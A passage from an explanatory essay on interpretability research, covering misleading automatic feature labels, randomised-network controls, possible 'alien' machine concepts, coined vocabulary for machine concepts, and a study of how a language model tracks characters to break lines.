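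All these scores depend on which examples the test includes. Suppose a model uses the label "dog" to sort 40 photographs into those that activate the invented unit and those that don't. If the test consists of the unit's top 20 images and 20 that leave it inactive, the model will sort nearly all 40 correctly. If the 20 active images come from anywhere in the unit's range, only about six will show dogs, and the model will get about 26 out of 40 right. The label is equally good in both tests, but the second score is lower because that test covers more of the unit's range.

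Ronge and colleagues checked some automatic labels by hand. They used Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters, and already published autoencoders for each of its 32 layers, with roughly 32,000 features per layer. The label "mentions of coffee and related terms" fit one feature in layer 18 well. The feature responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose steadily across four groups of sentences increasingly about coffee. When they strengthened the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

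A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model produced words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Similarly, a feature labelled as about Morocco responded to the letters "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Both features were labelled with topics but responded to spelling.

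An average score could easily hide this mistake. If a collection of text mentions coffee 50 times for every mention of a coffin, "references to coffee" has a precision of 98 per cent. To find the error, someone has to think of a word that contains "coff" and has nothing to do with coffee.

Labels also failed to tell similar features apart. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label and compared the five features' responses. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five lists. Another of the five, labelled as about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", didn't respond to "coffee" alone but did respond to "cup of poison". It seems to respond to what comes after "cup of" or "drank". Elsewhere, a feature labelled as about climate change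 was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues selected these cases, so we can't use them to estimate what share of labels are wrong. They also found abstract labels that worked, including one for expressions of grief and another for hypothetical phrases such as "would have". Still, their evidence shows that a label can seem sensible, and steering can even succeed, when the label is seriously wrong about what the feature tracks. For example, strengthening the "coff" feature might well make a model write about coffee.

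### Networks that have learned nothing

A labelling method should give different results for a trained network and a random one. Saliency maps, a popular kind of explanation in vision, highlight the pixels that most affected a network's answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a 2018 finding by Julius Adebayo and colleagues that some saliency maps still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Adebayo and colleagues compared this to edge detection, which can pick out the outline of a dog in a photograph, though only the viewer recognises it as a dog. The face-selective units in a shuffled AlexNet are a reason for similar caution about labelling single units.

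*Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon that seemed to respond, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The same mistake can make the layers of two unrelated networks seem to match.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the false result in the salmon study, but it doesn't remove every false discovery about a network. Suppose a simple classifier uses a trained network's activity to tell whether a film review is positive, and is right 70 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. If the same classifier reaches 65 per cent on a random network, most of its success comes from information already in the words that survived the random weights. *Dead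 Salmons* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised version of the network and comparing the results. Researchers can use other comparisons for other questions, such as randomising only one part of the network to test whether that part matters.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on several versions of the model:

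- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the learned list of numbers (the embedding) that stands for each token
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared.

A language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smaller models.

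The control helps explain the result. In a randomised model, the word "coffee" always enters as the same list of numbers, and the random weights turn it into another list that is still characteristic of "coffee". An autoencoder can find that pattern, and "the word coffee" is then an accurate label for it. In the control, "coffee" enters as a different list each time, so the autoencoder has no consistent pattern to find. The labels for the random models can therefore accurately describe what the features respond to without being evidence that the model learned anything.

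Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has a spread (entropy) of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four has a spread of 2 bits. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the randomised models, features mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. So the autoencoders found something in the trained model that they didn't find in the randomised ones, but the label scores didn't reflect it.

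Heap and colleagues note, however, that label scores did separate trained models from random ones in an earlier study of single-layer networks. In another study, on models trained to play board games, autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A researcher therefore needs to run the control each time rather than assume the result.

### Concepts that people lack

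So far, the right label has been an ordinary word or phrase that somebody failed to think of, such as "shaggy" or "the letters c-o-f-f". A network might also use a distinction that people have no concept for. Model metamers that a network classifies confidently but people see as noise are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the possibility using two sets, the machine's concepts *C*ₘ and the human interpreter's concepts *C*ₕ. Concepts in *C*ₘ but not in *C*ₕ are unfamiliar, but a person may be able to learn some of them. They reserve the term "alien concepts" for unfamiliar concepts that affect what the machine does and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. The border between fine and coarse texture was unfamiliar to most people, but it is not alien by this standard, because a sentence and two pictures are enough to explain it.

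If a network relied mainly on alien concepts, nobody could explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a contrasting view, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people could understand everything important to a network's behaviour, given enough time and good explanations, and its weak form is that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either form is true or specify how to measure "most".

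Pierucci and colleagues argue that many more concepts are possible than the ones people have. Ten units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide those states into two groups, a number with 309 digits. People could never usefully describe more than a tiny fraction of them. But this calculation doesn't show whether a trained network uses any distinction that people lack. It applies equally to ten light switches, which no one thinks have concepts, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these divisions mean nothing to a network.

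They then ask why, if networks could represent so many things, researchers keep finding familiar ones. They call this a Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no sign of extraterrestrials. The reason may be that networks trained on human photographs and writing mostly learn human categories, or that the methods look for those categories. Some methods need a human to name the concept in advance, and even those that don't, such as sparse autoencoders, are often credited for finding features that people can label.

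This kind of selection could be very misleading. Suppose a network has 600 familiar features and 400 unfamiliar ones. Researchers find convincing labels for 540 of the familiar features, wrongly attach familiar labels to 20 of the unfamiliar ones, and publish only the features they labelled. All 560 published features would look familiar, although 40 per cent of the network's features are unfamiliar.

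Some evidence suggests that selection explains at least part of the pattern. Ronge and colleagues found many features that they couldn't meaningfully interpret. In vision, Mahner and colleagues found dimensions unique to one network, which were harder to interpret but no less important. But a feature that nobody can interpret may be a fragment that the autoencoder produced, or a familiar concept that nobody has thought to test, rather than an alien concept.

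To find real cases, Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for an internal structure that researchers can locate repeatedly, that changes the network's behaviour when they alter it, and whose semantic labels stay weak or unstable. This is a sensible way to study a structure before anyone can say what it means. The last condition is weak, though, because it depends on how hard people have tried to find a label. For example, the feature in layer 29 could have met all three conditions before somebody typed "coffin".

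### Can people learn them?

In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues used chess to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts. They extracted concepts that seemed new to human chess from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes the study.

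This is good evidence that people can learn a concept even when it is unfamiliar. It also suggests that what is learnable depends on the learner, since a beginner could not have followed the same lessons. But Schut and colleagues deliberately looked for concepts they could teach, so their success doesn't show that most of AlphaZero's concepts are learnable, even by grandmasters. Chess is also a favourable case, because people had already spent centuries developing a vocabulary for it.

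Hewitt and colleagues propose that people coin new words for what machines learn, because they think old words encourage confirmation bias. In 2017, for instance, OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity rose and fell with the sentiment of a text, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather label its concept sentimentₘ (with *m* for machine), as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. This directly remedies what Smith called an inscription error.

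Hewitt and colleagues agree that a longer description in existing words could often replace a new word, but point out how awkward life would be without the word "house". A short word is also easier to combine with others, as in "houseboat". They add that a useful word needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair in a room would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything and so tells us little.

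They tried the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen target, compared with 69 per cent for ten truly random guesses. Adding a new word trained for variety to the request made Gemma's guesses much more varied. Another new word made Gemma far more likely to write answers of a requested length.

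Both of those words convey a human concept to the machine, and only the third experiment went the other way. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word to stand for what it scored highly. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this new sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The word clearly captured something about Gemma's preferences, and the "not good" responses included refusals to answer. But people already have a concept of a good answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a new word can convey a concept that people lack.

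A new word can also be too vague to test. If a researcher calls the shaggy unit a "dogₘ detector", no photograph can prove the name wrong until the researcher says what dogₘ includes. "High-low frequency detector" is a better kind of name for a vision unit, because it avoids a misleading everyday word and lets researchers predict which new patterns will excite the unit.

### How a language model tells that a line is full

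Researchers can also borrow a technical term from a better-understood system. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) do this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an Anthropic study of how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. They describe the task as perceptual and compare the model's features to two kinds of brain cell found in animals such as mice. Place cells are active when the animal is in a particular location, and boundary cells are active when it is a particular distance from a boundary such as a wall.

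A person writing on a card can see when the line is nearly full, but the model receives only a list of tokens, with no page or margin. In one of the study's examples, earlier lines suggested a limit of 50 characters and the current line had 42, which left 8. The next word was "aluminum", which needed 10 characters with its space and full stop, so the model had to start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model could usually predict the breaks.

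They found ten features that tracked the number of characters so far in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Other features tracked how much room was left. Researchers can then check the comparison with the brain one part at a time.

| In the animal | In the model |
|---|---|
| Each place cell prefers a region, and together the cells cover the surroundings. | Each feature prefers a range of counts, and the overlapping ranges cover the line. |
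| Brain cells that respond to larger numbers tend to respond to a wider range of them. | Features for later positions in the line cover wider ranges. |
| Boundary cells prefer different distances from a wall. | Boundary features prefer different numbers of characters before the limit. |
| The animal senses its surroundings as it moves through them. | The model has to estimate its position by combining the lengths of tokens. |

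The first three rows show real similarities in how the two systems respond. The last row shows a difference in how they get their information, so the term "place cell" would be a poor guide to the mechanism. In the model, several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, each make a rough estimate of the count, and the sum of their outputs is more accurate.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the count. Removing the part of its activity that carried the count did substantial harm only where the next token should have been a line break. When they replaced that activity with the average for a different count, they could change whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". These results support the label "character count" much more strongly than a set of top examples would, because the label predicted both where the damage would appear and what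 the replacement would do.

Even so, an easy test would have given the wrong idea of how the model stores the count. The model's activity follows a twisting curve through six dimensions, and the ten features mark out stretches of it. Yet a weighted sum of that activity could account for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count, which might suggest that the model has an internal number that grows with each character. Calling one of the features a "35-to-55-character feature" is accurate, but ten such labels could hide the fact that they all describe one quantity. Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of such needlessly fragmented descriptions a complexity tax.

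Gurnee and colleagues extended the comparison with perception by trying to create an illusion. Some of the attention heads that find the start of a line also respond to the characters @@, which mark a starting point in a format programmers use to list changes to code. Adding @@ to ordinary prose diverted the attention of those heads and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones came mainly from code. This resembles human illusions in which a usually helpful cue, such as perspective, misleads us about length. Gurnee and colleagues rightly don't claim a direct analogy, since two systems can be misled by usually helpful cues without sharing a mechanism.

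The biological terms contributed less than the mathematics. After finding one attention head that detected the approaching end of a line, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others. They based this prediction on the shape of the curve, not on anything known about boundary cells. The terms are most useful for suggesting things to check, such as whether the ranges widen.

The study also gives a reason for caution when researchers can't find a label for a feature. When Gurnee and colleagues looked through the examples that activated each feature, they found dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks, but could not tell how they differed. The differences became clear only when they tested the features on text they had wrapped themselves. If they had stopped earlier, they might have counted these features as uninterpretable, although any typist understands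 the concept of "how far along the line".

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same mechanism in several openly available models. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7 per cent of line breaks correctly, while a smaller Pythia model predicted 63.8 per cent, a difference T-Tech attributes to their training text. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 both had features that were most active at particular positions in the line, including one in Llama that peaked about 62 characters in. T-Tech did not intervene on these features, so its results show that the models track position but don't show how they use it. The features' published automatic labels often sounded plausible but missed the connection with position.
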